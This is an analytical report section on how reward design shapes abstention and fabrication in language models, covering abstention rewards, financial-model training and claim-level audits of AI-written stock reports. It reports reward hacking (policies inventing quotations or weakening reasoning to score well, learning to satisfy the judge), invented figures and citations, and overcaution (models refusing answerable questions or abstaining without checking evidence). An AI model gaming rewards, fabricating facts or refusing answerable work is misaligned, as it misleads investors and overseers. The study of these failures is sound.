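### Separate rewards for answers, abstentions and errors

A developer can also change the reward so that a model scores higher for admitting ignorance than for giving a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on factual questions with known answers. A correct answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and errors. The table shows results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, for one model that received retrieved documents and one that did not.

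| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B from memory, before training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Binary reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention in both models. In the model that answered from memory, it raised correct answers by 5 points and errors by 16. A reward that gives no credit for honestly expressing uncertainty would push a model that writes stock recommendations in the same direction.

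The three-way reward cut errors sharply but also reduced correct answers, by an amount that depended on the evidence available. With documents, Llama gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers than under the binary reward and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. Without documents, Qwen's correct answers fell by 10.4 points, to below their level before training, and its abstentions rose to two-thirds of all questions. Abstaining that often is safe but of little use to a client who wants advice.

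Under GRPO, rewards of +1, 0 and −1 are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0, so an abstention in effect gets half marks. The honest hedge on the Tarnholt rubric scored only 0.21, less than even a detected fabrication.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
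| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced errors by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same diminishing return when they varied the penalty for errors. Their method, reinforced hesitation, trains a model with the kind of confidence-threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. The penalty for an error is $\lambda$, so answering scores better on average than abstaining when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems.

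| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and lowered correct answers by one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowered errors by another 3.5 points, but it also lowered correct answers by about 25 points. An investor who could lose a lot from one false earnings figure might still prefer the higher penalty.

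An abstention can also prompt another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each problem from the most cautious model to progressively bolder ones until one answered. When they left out the model trained without a penalty, the others answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly. For stocks, checking the filings would be a more natural next step, because a bolder model that had never seen Tarnholt's results could only guess.

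All of these rewards require a grader that has the right answers, so a developer who wanted to use them for stock recommendations would first have to give the grader reference figures.

### When the penalty teaches refusal

With a high enough penalty, a model may stop answering altogether. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a penalty of 20 led their model to abstain on every logic puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300.

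Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how a model can learn to refuse questions it could answer. This can happen when most training questions are so hard for the model that answering everything would lose points on average. Each error makes the model more likely to abstain, and if one shared tendency governs that choice for all questions, it also abstains more on the easy ones. As it abstains more, it gets fewer rewards that could reverse the trend. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model (the "KL anchor" of the title), weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

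The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of attempting one fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed only the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a larger model, the probability fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

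Training a model to answer from memory about thousands of small companies would probably create these conditions, since most of its guesses at their latest earnings would be wrong. The model might then decline to discuss even well-known companies such as Apple. TruthRL may have avoided this because its training questions were easier for the models, or because retrieved documents made them easier.

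Because GRPO tends to cancel out the size of a penalty, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 when a group contains only one attempt among many abstentions. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5 to require 82% confidence would in effect require 50%.

Che and colleagues instead propose making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence. One part of the reward depends on the answer and another on how well the confidence matches the outcome. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. In three runs with the small model, the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, Mohamadi and colleagues got better results with their own method than with a similar confidence-trained model whenever errors carried a penalty, so it remains unclear which approach is better.

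Other researchers try to correct refusal while the model is learning it. *KARL* (2026) criticizes methods like TruthRL for refusing too often and losing accuracy. *TIAR* (2026) adapts abstention training to the difficulty of each question, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does something similar for models that search. Because refusing takes less effort than a long search, that method gives a smaller reward for refusing questions the model can probably answer, and reduces the reward further if refusals become too common.

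### Which way current models err

For years, models' usual fault was answering too readily. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, for instance because they left out a necessary fact or rested on a false premise. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. They often expressed doubt while working through a problem, then invented the missing information and gave a firm answer.

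Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one open model at successive stages of training and found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced abstention. A system prompt listing the situations in which to abstain helped. Stating a penalty for errors seems to help less. In tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, eleven leading models of 2025 typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt set the penalty at 100 points.

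The problem persists in newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 models abstained less on flawed instructions for robots when they reasoned longer. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites RealFin, a finance benchmark on which general-purpose models committed to answers too readily when questions had missing premises.

Some of the newest models abstain too often. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, Claude Fable 5.1 abstained 36% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with another wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and most models barely changed.

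Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is among the options, which is a harsh way to score a model that has no information about the finding. Astra was cautious, and when it did choose an option, it was right 54% of the time across both versions of the test, compared with 26% to 38% for the other models.

GPT-6 Astra's caution is harder to defend when it could have checked the evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models that can call up satellite images. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs on answerable questions that asked it to recognize what the images showed. In 95% of those abstentions, it had not opened an image. A stock-writing model with the same habit would report that Tarnholt's earnings were unavailable without having opened the 10-K.

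### A firm rating with a missing fact

The experiments suggest that demanding conviction without support is more of a problem than conviction itself. The decisive rubric failed where the packet couldn't support a conclusion and passed a weak test where it could. In the TruthRL experiments, Llama under the binary reward gave wrong answers to 57.2% of the CRAG questions from memory and to 39.5% with retrieved documents. Better evidence reduced the errors under the same pressure to answer, but 39.5% is still about twice the error rate under the three-way reward. Retrieval doesn't find everything, and a reward that always favors answering does so even when the search finds nothing.

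A stock rating is a decision that an investor can reasonably make on incomplete evidence. In the stock experiment of *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), the prompt forbids "hold" and tells the model to choose "buy" or "sell" according to which way the evidence leans, even if it is mixed. The model can follow that instruction by using judgment, without adding facts that the evidence lacks. A criterion that requires an FDA date is different, because if Tarnholt has no application under review, the model can satisfy it only by inventing a date.

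A recommendation can give a firm rating and still note that a fact is missing. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system that answers questions about a central bank's annual report, abstains claim by claim. It states the claims that pass an audit, marks the others as insufficiently supported, and declines to answer only if none passes. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a related behavior by giving extra reward to abstentions that correctly identify what is missing.

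On the Tarnholt rubric, a developer could apply this idea by giving $c$ points, out of the 3 for naming a dated catalyst, to the statement "I found no dated catalyst". Suppose that none exists, and that the judge detects an invented one with probability $p$ and then withholds both the catalyst's 3 points and the 2 points for avoiding unsupported claims. On those two criteria, the honest statement earns $c+2$ and an invention earns $5(1-p)$ on average, so honesty pays when

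$$p>\frac{3-c}{5}.$$

If the statement earns no credit, the judge has to detect more than 60% of invented catalysts for the reward to favour honesty. If it earns 2 points, more than 20% is enough. At the full 3 points, any chance of detection favours honesty, but a policy that could have found a real catalyst gains nothing by searching for one unless the judge can tell that the statement is false. The developer could avoid that problem by giving credit for the statement only when the search log shows that the policy looked for a catalyst.

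## Training experiments on financial models

The graders in the abstention experiments had the right answers. Stock pickers have no such answers in advance, but prices eventually show which shares rose, and a developer can use that as a reward. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Trade-R1*, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) added rewards for the form of a written thesis in *Trading-R1*. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a model on examples of financial prose and counted the figures it made up. Ben Shoham and colleagues compared their rubric-trained business adviser's suggestions with estimates of how such actions affect profits.

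None of the four studies trained a model on a conviction rubric for stock recommendations and then counted invented earnings figures, catalysts or multiples. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on such a rubric, one with a closed-book judge and the other with a judge that can read the company's filings, and then check both copies' recommendations against those filings.

### A reward for picking shares that rise

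Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a long summary of the day's financial news and market data. Each prompt also assigned one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends or for distressed companies with new managers. The model reasoned at length and then named shares to buy or sell. Its reward was the return on its picks over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on a market index.

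The training data covered Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, and the test covered July to October 2025. The researchers also tested the same policies on US shares, which they had not used in training. The table shows four versions of the model. The last two also received a reward for well-supported reasoning.

| Training reward | Return, Chinese shares | Hallucination rate | Return, US shares | Hallucination rate |
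|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.6% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Return only | 37.6% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Return plus a fixed bonus for support | 39.4% | 0.4% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Return scaled by support | 37.8% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 8.0% |

On Chinese shares, training on returns alone raised the return by 5 points but also raised the hallucination rate about twelvefold, which a developer tracking only the return would have missed.

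Sun and colleagues suggest that the policy memorized which shares did well during the training period, picked them regardless of the news, and made up the reasons. The poor US results fit this explanation, though the researchers did not test it directly. If a memorized share doesn't appear in the day's news, almost any specific reason for buying it will be unsupported.

The returns are weak evidence of skill. They cover four months in which both markets rose, and none of the four versions beat the index in either market on the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to volatility.

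### Checking the reasons against the news

To reward support, the researchers needed a judge that could compare the model's reasons with a document of nearly 30,000 tokens. They first search the news for each chosen share and keep the passages closest in meaning to the model's answer. A judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, then gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- factuality, for whether the evidence supports the reasoning;
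- deduction, for whether the decision follows from the reasoning;
- consistency, for whether the decision fits the evidence.

The average of the three is the support score $s$. If $r$ is the return after subtracting the index and costs, the version that scales returns by support uses the reward

$$G(r,s)=\begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0,\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the news reports Tarnholt's real earnings and does not mention the FDA. One answer recommends buying the shares because of the earnings and scores 1.0 for factuality, 1.0 for deduction and 0.7 for consistency, so $s$ is 0.9. Another recommends buying them because of an invented FDA decision. Its factuality score is 0.1, but the recommendation still follows from the false reason, so the other two scores stay the same and $s$ is 0.6.

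| Tarnholt's return after index and costs | Real reason, $s=0.9$ | Invented reason, $s=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| +4 points | 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 | 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 |
| −4 points | −4 × 1.1 = −4.4 | −4 × 1.4 = −5.6 |

The real reason scores 1.2 more than the invented one in both cases. If the reward were simply $r\times s$, the real reason would still score higher after a gain (3.6 against 2.4) but lower after a loss (−3.6 against −2.4), so weak reasoning would reduce the penalty for a bad pick.

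Sun and colleagues trained a policy on that simpler reward for comparison. Its average support score was 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones, and its hallucination rate was 10.4% on profitable picks and 17.6% on losing ones. They conclude that it learned to weaken its reasoning to soften losses. But the future return isn't available to the model when it writes, so the difference may be partly because its poorly supported picks did worse. With the asymmetric reward, the hallucination rate was 0.1% on profitable picks and 0.2% on losing ones.

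The asymmetric reward does not always favor the honest answer. If the answer with the invented reason had picked a different share that gained more than about 5.1 points, its reward would have exceeded the honest answer's 5.6. When a share tracks the index, $r$ is near zero, so support hardly affects the reward.

The researchers also argue that halving the reward for an unsupported gain reduces the noise in training, because it cuts the variance to a quarter. This reduction may not occur under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. If every answer in a group has an equally unsupported gain, the standard deviation halves too, and dividing by it cancels the reduction.

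Selecting passages also mattered. When the judge read the whole document instead, the trained policy's hallucination rate was 2.7%, slightly above the untrained model's 1.9%, and its return was 26.5%. Giving a judge the right documents may not be enough if it has to find the relevant lines itself.

On US shares, the policy trained with the asymmetric reward had a hallucination rate of 8.0%, above the untrained model's 6.9%. It did better than the return-only policy but did not match the near-perfect result on Chinese shares.

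### What the hallucination rate measured

*Trade-R1* does not define its hallucination rate or say what measured it. It names only one judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, which also supplied the training scores. If that judge also measured the hallucination rate, the fall to 0.1% partly shows that the policy learned to satisfy the judge. The rise to 22.5% is less open to this objection, because the return-only policy was never trained on the judge's scores.

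Given the same news on Chinese shares, Claude 4 Sonnet had a rate of 20.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.6%, compared with 1.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The two larger models date from 2025, but they were much stronger than Qwen3-8B. One possible reason for their higher rates is that larger models add true background knowledge, which a check against the news would count as unsupported.

The 1.1-point gap between 8.0% and 6.9% may also be due to chance. Sun and colleagues averaged over five random seeds and reported a standard deviation of 19.1 points around the 8.0%. Five non-negative rates averaging 8.0% could have a standard deviation of at most 17.9 points, so the reported figure probably describes the spread of individual answers and doesn't show how much the rate varied between seeds.

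One published answer gives unsupported reasons for picking real stocks. The prompt, dated 13 August 2025, asks for distressed companies with new management teams. The model writes repeatedly that the news mentions no new managers at the candidate companies, then picks five anyway. It picks CoreWeave because strong sales guidance "might indicate restructuring efforts". At one point it calls a 570% yearly rise in G. Willi-Food's earnings per share a 570% "beat", though the news gives no forecast for comparison. The paper doesn't specify which version of the model wrote the answer. The final output lists only the companies and the instruction to buy, so an investor who read nothing else would not see that the model had found no mention of new managers.

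### A return reward and a conviction rubric

A reward based only on returns depends on which shares the model picks, not on what it writes about them, so a Tarnholt purchase earns the same reward whether the FDA date is real, invented or missing. Under the 14-point Tarnholt rubric, an invented date would earn 3 points.

The return-only run therefore shows that a model's reasons can get worse when the reward doesn't depend on them, even with the news in the prompt. A conviction rubric with a closed-book judge would also directly reward invented specifics, and a policy working from memory would have fewer real ones to use. Both differences suggest more fabrication, but *Trade-R1* can't show how much more. A rubric also rewards things that a return does not, such as stating risks, and some of its criteria might limit fabrication.

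Returns have one advantage over a closed-book judge, because inventing earnings in an answer won't raise the share price. But if the policy buys Tarnholt because of a false figure and the shares happen to rise, the reward still reinforces the false figure.

### Rewarding the form of a thesis

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write recommendations similar to an analyst's. The model received 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of prices, news, company accounts, analyst ratings and economic data, then wrote a long thesis and gave one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. The training data covered 14 large US companies and index funds.

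Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on example theses whose reasoning other models had worked out backwards from a recommendation. A commercial model read the data and made the recommendation, a second model inferred the steps that could have led to it, and a third wrote those steps out in detail. These models had the data, so the reasons could be real. But a model trained on such examples may also learn to find support for a conclusion it has already reached.

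The reinforcement learning used separate rewards for structure, evidence and the final decision. The structure reward gave full marks for five to seven analysis sections and added credit for headings, bullet points, bold text and tables, without checking their content.

The evidence reward is the most relevant to fabrication, because its designers introduced it to reduce hallucination. They had found that longer reasoning could make their small model less faithful to its input. Each bullet point is supposed to contain an opinion, a quotation and a source, and it earns

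$$R_{\text{bullet}}=0.4\,O+0.35\,Q+0.25\,S.$$

$Q$ is 1 if the bullet contains italic text, which counts as a quotation. $S$ is 1 if it contains text in code formatting, which counts as a source. $O$ is 1 if the opinion is 15 to 90 words long and the bullet has both a quotation and a source. If either is missing, $O$ cannot exceed 0.3.

The formula does not check whether the quotation appears in the input. A bullet about Tarnholt with an invented sentence in italics and "10-K" in code formatting scores 1.00, while a truthful bullet with neither scores at most 0.12. The reward for a whole section combines the number of bullets, ideally four to seven, with the harmonic mean of their scores, which one low score can sharply lower.

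Suppose a section has three bullets with real quotations, and the model is about to add a claim that no quotation in the input supports.

| What the model does | Reward for the section |
|---|---|
| Adds the claim with an invented quotation | 1.00 |
| Leaves the claim out | 0.925 |
| Adds the claim without a quotation or source | 0.55 |

Leaving the claim out lowers the reward only slightly, but GRPO can magnify that difference when the answers in a group are otherwise alike. The reward strongly discourages the third option, even though that option is honest.

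Requiring quotations in *Trading-R1* may still have reduced fabrication, since a model can easily copy a sentence from the prompt. The training pipeline also selected examples with "professional and faithful claims" for further study. However, the paper's main results cover returns and risk, not how many quotations were real. The researchers acknowledge that hallucinations persist, particularly when small models handle long, noisy inputs.

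A model can quote its source accurately and still mislead an investor. One of the researchers' data sources, for example, wrongly gave the price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 as 38.

The decision reward compares the rating with a label based on price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days. The text calls these forward returns, but the printed algorithm compares each day's price with earlier ones. The labels are 15% strong buy, 32% buy, 38% hold, 12% sell and 3% strong sell. A correct rating earns 1 point. A hold rating loses 1 point when the label is buy or sell and 1.5 when it is strong buy or strong sell.

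With those proportions, a policy that knew nothing and always answered "hold" would average −0.33, while one that always answered "buy" would average −0.06. "Buy" scores better even though "hold" is the most common correct answer. (These averages use the reward table as printed, with the model's rating in the rows. The researchers say they meant to penalize false buy signals more heavily, but the printed table does the opposite. With rows and columns swapped, the two averages would be about −0.18 and −0.19.)

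This part of the reward therefore favors firm ratings, much as a conviction rubric would, but a model can give a firm rating without inventing facts. In this design, the evidence reward is the part that can give credit for invented details.

### Learning to fill in the figures

Xiao's model was trained on examples before reinforcement learning, a common step called supervised fine-tuning. Li and Liu found that this step alone, with no rubric or judge, can teach a model to invent figures. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small and now old model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks. They also trained a second version, adding 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises.

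Both versions and the original model then summarized 240 passages. Of these, 80 were excerpts from real 10-Ks and 160 were synthetic. Half the passages contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars, and half did not. Li and Liu sorted fabrications into three levels by how hard they are to detect. The Tarnholt examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the summary invents | Illustration | What it takes to detect it |
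|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | An amount with a currency | "Operating cash flow of \$96 million" | A search for currency amounts, compared with the source |
| Covert-explicit | An absolute number without a currency | "Net income reached 96 million" | Extracting every number and comparing it with the source |
| Covert-implicit | A trend, comparison or percentage | "Debt remained stable" | Understanding what the sentence claims |

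The clearest results come from the passages without absolute figures, where any currency amount in the summary must be unsupported. Overt inventions appeared in 0.8% of the original model's summaries, compared with 96.7% after fine-tuning on financial writing and 90.0% after the broader training.

Over all 240 passages, the overt rates were 5.4%, 82.5% and 90.8%. (The last figure is from the tables; the abstract gives 98%.) These rates are less reliable because the automatic detector also flagged some amounts that the original model had copied correctly from 10-Ks. The detector did even worse on the covert-implicit level, where it flagged the original model for repeating phrases from the source, such as "remained stable".

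One excerpt reported 142% growth in Nvidia's data center revenue but gave no dollar amounts. The original model's summary repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income, none of which was in the excerpt.

Some invented figures recurred across unrelated passages. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those from the version with broader training. The models seem to have learned to include revenue and cash flow figures in financial summaries, and to have invented them when the source gave none. Automatic ratings of the first version's output fell from 4.7 to 1.6 out of 5 for summaries but rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for lists of key points, which suggests that its output had become more professional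 in form but less accurate.

The evidence is mixed for Li and Liu's further conclusion that practising calculations makes invention worse. On passages with figures, the overt rate was 69.2% for the version trained only on financial writing and 91.7% for the broader version, which had also practised calculations. On passages without figures, the order was reversed. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 writing examples. Its overall rate was 64.6%, about 26 points below the broader version's. But this model got stuck repeating sentences on synthetic passages, which left less room for invention, so the gap probably overstates the harm from calculation practice.

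The small, synthetic training set may have made the effect unusually strong, and a larger set that paired each figure with its source might not produce it. The effect is a danger for a stock-writing model that later goes through reinforcement learning, because if nearly every answer contains an invented figure when that stage begins, most GRPO groups will have no honest answer to reward.

### Business advice judged by its likely effects

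Of the four experiments, the one by Ben Shoham and colleagues is the closest to rubric training for stock recommendations. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to read a business's financial records and suggest one action to raise its gross profit. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the advice against the eleven yes-or-no criteria described earlier, ten for quality and one for serious harm.

The criteria that require facts and figures to come from the records guard against invention, and the judge needs the records to apply them properly. But one point is for quantifying the expected impact and a separate point is for basing the estimate on a value in the records, so a model with no basis for an estimate can still earn the first point by making one up.

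Because a high score might show only that the policy had learned to please the judge, the researchers also estimated whether the advice would work. A separate language model matched each suggestion to one of 60 standard business actions, and the researchers estimated each action's effect from the records of businesses that had or hadn't taken it. For business $i$, they calculated

$$\phi_i=(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0)+\frac{A_i}{\hat e}(Y_i-\hat\mu_1)-\frac{1-A_i}{1-\hat e}(Y_i-\hat\mu_0).$$

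$Y_i$ is the business's actual growth in gross profit over a year, and $A_i$ is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if not. Statistical models predict its growth with the action ($\hat\mu_1$), its growth without it ($\hat\mu_0$), and the probability that a business in its position would take the action ($\hat e$). The first term is the predicted effect, and the other two correct it using whether the business took the action and how much its gross profit grew.

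For example, suppose the models predict that a business will grow 6% with the action and 4% without it, and that its probability of taking the action is 0.5. If the business took the action and grew 8%, the estimated effect is $2+2/0.5=6$ percentage points. Single estimates are noisy, so the researchers averaged them over businesses with similar probabilities of taking the same action. They then assigned each new suggestion the average for its action and probability group.

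| Model | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated lift in profit growth | Share of advice with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on the rubric | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

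Training on the rubric raised the estimated lift by about a third, from 0.0170 to 0.0228, and made harmful advice less common. This suggests that a rubric can improve financial advice and not just its appearance, at least when the judge can refer to the records.

However, the judge's score was a poor guide to which of the other models gave the best advice. The untrained Qwen model ranked last on the judge's score but second on estimated lift. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge, ranked third on the judge's score and last on estimated lift. Ben Shoham and colleagues suggest that the rubric gives higher scores to well-formed advice, with concrete figures, named suppliers and acknowledged risks, while the estimate depends only on the recommended action.

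The estimates come from past records rather than an experiment, so they could be wrong if something not in the records affected both a business's choices and its profits. They also exclude advice that matched none of the 60 actions.

The larger limit for fabrication is that the matching step discards the figures. A suggestion to renegotiate with a supplier whose prices rose 40% gets the same estimate as one that says 4%, whichever number is in the records. The researchers also don't report how often the trained model met the criterion on stated facts, so the higher estimated lift doesn't show whether it invented fewer figures. Returns wouldn't show an investor whether a stock-picking model invents figures either. On Chinese shares, the return-only policy in *Trade-R1* earned more than the untrained model but had a much higher hallucination rate.

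## Audits of stock reports and recommendations written by models

Haque and colleagues checked reports from four research agents claim by claim to find out how often models invent figures. Research agents search the web, read what they find and write a long answer. These four came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity and ran on models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Sonar Reasoning). Much stronger models have since replaced these, so current agents probably make fewer errors.

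The researchers picked 25 S&P 500 companies at random from technology, finance and health care. They collected 100 professional reports on them from two research firms, A and B, covering two quarters of fiscal 2025. They used OpenAI's o3 to list what each firm's reports contain, then prompted the agents to follow each list. Each agent therefore wrote about the same companies in two formats.

### Checking each claim against its citation

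GPT-5 split the agents' reports into claims and paired each claim with the page it cited. GPT-4.1 then read the page and decided whether it supported the claim. If the page's text couldn't be extracted, GPT-4o searched the web for the source. The table shows the averages for reports in Firm A's format.

| Agent | Claims per report | Supported by the citation | Not in the cited source | Link too general, changing or inaccessible | Numeric claims supported | Descriptive claims supported |
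|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23.4 | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 24.7 | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 27.4 | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 19.1 | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 50.2% | 61.9% |

The average OpenAI report therefore had two or three claims that were not in its sources, and the average Grok report had six or seven. An investor would have to open the links to find out which claims they were.

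Citations supported numeric claims less often than descriptive ones for all four agents, by 4.5 percentage points for OpenAI and 15 for Perplexity. In Firm B's format, this held for every agent except Perplexity, whose citations supported 81.4% of its numeric claims and 77.6% of its descriptive ones. The descriptive rates are less reliable because a report typically had only two to five descriptive claims.

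### Unsupported claims and invented facts

Some unsupported claims were false. One report said the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the closing date as 3 November. The error resembles a fabricated catalyst because it puts a precise but wrong date on a regulatory decision, although the decision had already been made.

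Other unsupported claims were true. A report correctly valued Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at about \$35 billion, but the agent had invented the source it cited, a press release at a web address that had never existed, as far as the researchers could tell from a web archive. Another report gave Amazon's share count as about 10.6 billion, which other evidence confirms, but cited an article that doesn't mention the number.

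In Firm B's format, citations supported only 45.0% of Gemini's claims, against 83.0% of OpenAI's. Most of the difference came from links that the checker couldn't use, which accounted for 43.3% of Gemini's claims. The share of claims missing from the cited source was nearly the same for both agents (11.7% for Gemini and 10.8% for OpenAI). Gemini's reports were therefore much harder to verify, but they may not have contained much more fabrication.

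Haque and colleagues also sorted the citations into high-trust sources, such as regulatory filings and Reuters, and low-trust ones, such as posts on X. In Firm A's format, 45% of Grok's citations and 12% of OpenAI's were low-trust. One report cited an X post for an 18% rise in Amazon's advertising revenue. The figure may well be right, but the check shows only that the agent copied it correctly.

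### Why the human reports are not a clean baseline

Professional analysts often give no citations, so the researchers instead had GPT-5.2 extract the claims from the analysts' reports and search the web for evidence on each one. For Firm A, it confirmed 75.9% of the claims, could not verify 19.4% and marked 4.7% as errors.

That 4.7% is not directly comparable with the 11.2% for OpenAI's agent because the tests differed. An analyst's claim passed if supporting evidence was found anywhere, whereas an agent's claim had to appear on the page it cited. The Ansys price and the Amazon share count would probably both have passed the test for human reports.

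Some of the analysts' errors may not have been errors either. The checker flagged any difference above 1%, and when the researchers reviewed some of the flagged cases, they found mostly rounding and conflicting evidence. For example, one report said that Johnson & Johnson bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for \$6 billion, while the announced price was \$6.5 billion. Another listed CVS's 2023 operating income as \$14.6 billion, while the company reported \$13.7 billion in its release. The Firm B results are even harder to use, because the published shares add up to only 56%.

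### Which figures failed

The researchers also sorted the unsupported numeric claims by type. The table gives each type's share of an agent's errors and leaves out the smallest categories.

| Type of figure | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements (revenue, earnings per share) | 15.6% | 13.6% | 23.4% | 23.9% |
| Business segments and products | 9.4% | 6.2% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
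| Company guidance, analysts' forecasts and targets | 3.1% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Growth rates | 3.1% | 7.4% | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| Dividends, buybacks and share splits | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| Margins and returns | 12.5% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Company value and valuation multiples | 12.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings | 31.3% | 18.5% | 0.8% | 5.4% |

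Statement figures were the largest category for Grok and Perplexity, but they made up less than a quarter of each agent's errors. A checker that looked only for false revenue and earnings would have missed the rest. The table doesn't show which type of figure agents are most likely to get wrong when they quote it, because an agent that quotes revenue more often than margins will also get revenue wrong more often. The error counts are also small. OpenAI's percentages fit a total of 32 errors, ten of them ESG ratings.

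The report format may explain those ten. An OpenAI report on Apple in Firm A's format has an ESG risk section that gives the company a score of 18.7. Commercial rating firms produce such scores, and an agent may not find one on an open web page. If the format still requires a score, the agent has much the same reason to make one up as a policy has to make up a dated catalyst when its rubric awards points for one. Haque and colleagues did not test this explanation.

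### High marks for weakly supported reports

GPT-5 separately graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) for coverage, coherence, depth and the quality of their assumptions. In a trial on eight companies, it agreed with finance experts on 80% of comparisons between reports.

Gemini's reports had the highest average score of the four agents, at 2.31, but their citations supported only 69.6% of their claims. OpenAI's reports scored 2.02, and their citations supported 86.0% of their claims. Firm A's analysts scored 2.84. Gemini also ranked first in Firm B's format, where its citations supported 45.0% of its claims.

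A developer who used these grades as a reward would therefore have favored Gemini's reports over OpenAI's, even though readers could confirm fewer of Gemini's claims. Four agents are too few to establish a general conflict between quality and support. Perplexity came second on both measures, and Grok came last on support and tied for the lowest quality score.

### Growth rates and multiples without reasons

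The agents' valuations had faults that no citation check would find. One report assumed that a company's revenue would grow 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, but its own table had revenue rising from \$128.7 billion to \$250 billion, or nearly 10% a year. At 8%, revenue would reach only about \$221 billion. Another report based its valuation on operating margins of 32% to 34%, while its forecast table showed margins above 35% in the last two years.

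A closed-book judge could catch both contradictions. Haque and colleagues found hardly any such contradictions in the professional reports. They suspect that the agents research each section separately and never reconcile the sections.

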